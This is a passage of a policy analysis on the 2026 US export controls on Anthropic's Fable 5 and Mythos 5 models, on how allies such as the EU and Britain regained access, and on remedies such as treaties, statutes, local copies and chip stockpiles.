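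Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order did not keep foreigners from the capabilities revealed in the Amazon report, because they could get them elsewhere, including from China.

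The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without first publishing a rule for the whole industry. It relied on two powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

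Neither power fit well, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department appeared to be treating an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns specific countries, yet the letter applied to Canadians and Japanese as well as Chinese. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

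The choice of instrument matters to allies whatever the courts decide. An is-informed letter can take effect immediately, and the department sends it to the company, so a foreign government may learn of it only when the service stops.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, regained access.

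Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. No foreign government was party to these terms.

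### The G7 summit in Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked Lutnick about wider access to advanced American models. They discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be either countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). If the partners are countries, a government can negotiate for all its hospitals and banks, whereas a scheme based on companies would let Washington admit one German bank and refuse another.

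About a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. Amodei suggested cooperation on access to frontier models, along with the chip trade and security measures in his June essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would set standards for testing models and impartially analyze their risks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. This account comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relies largely on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC.

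Amodei was asking Washington to lead five days after it had forced his main products offline. His position is consistent if he thinks allies would get steadier access through an agreed scheme than through improvised orders. Such a scheme would also reopen foreign markets to his company.

European leaders mostly asked for access. According to The National, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that sharing was in the "mutual interest" because the two sides' financial systems were connected. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that the technology's potential should be available to all countries but that Europe also had to catch up.

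The leaders' written commitments were much narrower. The G7 (2026) asked finance ministers and central bank governors to work with financial supervisors and industry to assess how frontier AI affects financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) also quotes a commitment to "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. A group of cyber experts is to exchange more information "as appropriate". A bank supervisor in Rome might learn more about Mythos 5 from this work, but none of these commitments entitles anyone in Italy to use it.

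### The "trusted partners" scheme after June

The end of the controls did not restore allied access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for foreign members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June, but the export controls took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU and the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration while the controls were still in force.

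In the days before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, European allies wanted access to the new models for cyber defence, but the subject was barely on the official agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Mythos. NATO is an obvious place to agree on shared access, since its members already exchange secrets and promise to defend each other, but a formal discussion would have exposed a disagreement between the United States and many of the other members.

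By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The criteria remained unclear. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that people outside the administration were unsure about the trusted partner programme, even though membership had become valuable to American companies.

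The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not use.

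A three-month delay is long for this technology, since Kimi is only about three months behind the best public models. An ally that always waits that long for American models may gain little over one that downloads Kimi for ordinary work. The American models are still worth waiting for in cybersecurity, where the gap is wider.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped check Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. In September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute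 tests*.

The administration reversed this request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again share models with the institute before release, but sharing is voluntary, so Britain has no right to this access.

The terms of access to the latest restricted model look more regular. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access through verification programmes, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Allies can plan around an application process more easily than an unpublished list, but Anthropic still decides who gets access and must obey any new order from the Commerce Department. No public commitment from the G7, NATO or Pax Silica obliges the US government to keep an ally's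 access open.

### A mistake or a warning

There are good reasons to see the June order as an improvised security measure. It applied to one company, used an ill-suited legal instrument, and cut off American customers along with foreign ones. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5 that month after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the US defence department, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk", so some of the trouble may have been specific to the company. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, once it had a technical fix and new promises.

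Others think the episode revealed how access now works. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that a small group of officials increasingly decides who may use frontier models, on grounds of national security and by standards outsiders can't see. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Act. The EU and the US can both ask to examine a model, but the EU's powers are set out in published law, whereas the American order of 2 June uses a classified threshold to determine which models it covers.

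These two readings are compatible. The order may well have been a mistake, but American officials and an American company decided when to correct it, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. An ally could ask for access but had no right to invoke if refused.

The September request is harder to dismiss as a mistake. No newly discovered flaw in a model prompted it, and the official quoted by Politico presented it as a standing policy. It also affected one of America's closest intelligence partners. The quick reversal reduces the likely loss from such decisions, but two restrictions on allies in four months suggest more will follow.

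How far an ally can rely on the United States depends on what it is buying. Neither policy has capped chips for the 18 close allies, and the end of the Diffusion Rule loosened the limits on everyone else. General-purpose models have had one interruption of less than three weeks, which a prepared company could survive. Models with strong cyber abilities have reached allies late and on changing terms. The boundary between these two kinds of model may move, because each new general-purpose model is better at finding software flaws than the one before. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If his colleagues agree, they will probably want to restrict more of them.

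In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere says that in response, governments will join Pax Silica and work with American companies where they can, and "build around what we can't". His company would benefit if they did, but European and Canadian policy since June largely fits his description.

### Guarantees in treaties and laws

The most direct remedy would be a treaty in which the United States promised not to cut off a partner that followed agreed rules. The treaty could define the permitted reasons for suspending access and require notice. Omran Sharaf, a UAE official, has asked for something close to this, in which partners would help set the controls that Washington would otherwise impose on them.

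The main weakness of a treaty is that governments rarely sign away their power to act on national security, the reason Lutnick gave in June for the order. A treaty with a broad security exception would have allowed the order, and the Senate might not approve one with a narrow exception. A president can also leave a treaty, as Trump left the agreement with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

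An act of Congress might protect allies better than a treaty that a president could abandon. It could require published criteria and, except during an attack, a few weeks' notice to existing users in named countries. Anthropic also wants a statutory process, and accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says the process should be transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Congress would probably still include an emergency power, and a later Congress could repeal the law. But a president would have to justify an exception, which was not required in June.

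Companies can make promises too. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. A lawsuit might eventually establish that the order was illegal, but the company would normally have to comply in the meantime. The June controls ended before most courts would have reached a decision.

### Local copies, spare chips and mutual dependence

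An ally could avoid a sudden cut-off by keeping a model's weights on its own servers. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies from the 18 close allies receive the weights of advanced closed models under strict security standards. But an American company must obey an order from Washington even if its server is in Frankfurt, so the copy would have to belong to a German operator with the legal right to keep using it.

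Developers would be reluctant to agree, because each extra copy gives thieves another target and a stolen model can't be recalled. They might accept the risk for an older model kept as a backup, but such a model would not give a cyber defence agency the tools it needs against the newest attacks.

Countries can use open-weight models without negotiating for access. Singapore, one of the first members of Pax Silica, is building its national AI programme on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to RUSI. This protects Singapore from an American decision to switch off a model, but the country still depends on Alibaba for new versions and on American companies for chips.

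Some countries would prefer their own models. A group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to design what it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects can bring full independence. Leicht's $500 billion estimate gives an idea of how much they could cost.

Stockpiling chips would protect a country against a different threat, a halt in deliveries. A reserve of 10,000 chips would cost about $1 billion, based on Leicht's figure of nearly $100,000 per chip, including the data centre. The government could rent the chips to universities and companies, and take them back for essential services in an emergency. But the chips would soon become outdated, and they would be useless in a case like June's unless the country also had a model to run on them. Chips that needed regular permission from the supplier to work would offer even less protection.

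The last remedy is for allies to deter a cut-off by being able to retaliate against the United States. Japan and the Netherlands have the most obvious means, since American policy towards China depends on their controls on chipmaking equipment. The Carnegie Endowment notes that they have many ways to delay cooperation and that Washington has few ways to force them to cooperate. In the worst case, they could relax their existing controls, which would help Chinese chipmakers catch up.

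That threat could deter a long embargo on chips, but it is too drastic a response to a three-week interruption or a delayed safety test. Carrying it out would also strengthen China, which neither government wants. Washington could retaliate by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, though the Carnegie Endowment considers this diplomatically risky. Most allies have no such leverage. Portugal, for example, would depend on the Dutch being willing to risk ASML's business to protect Portuguese hospitals.
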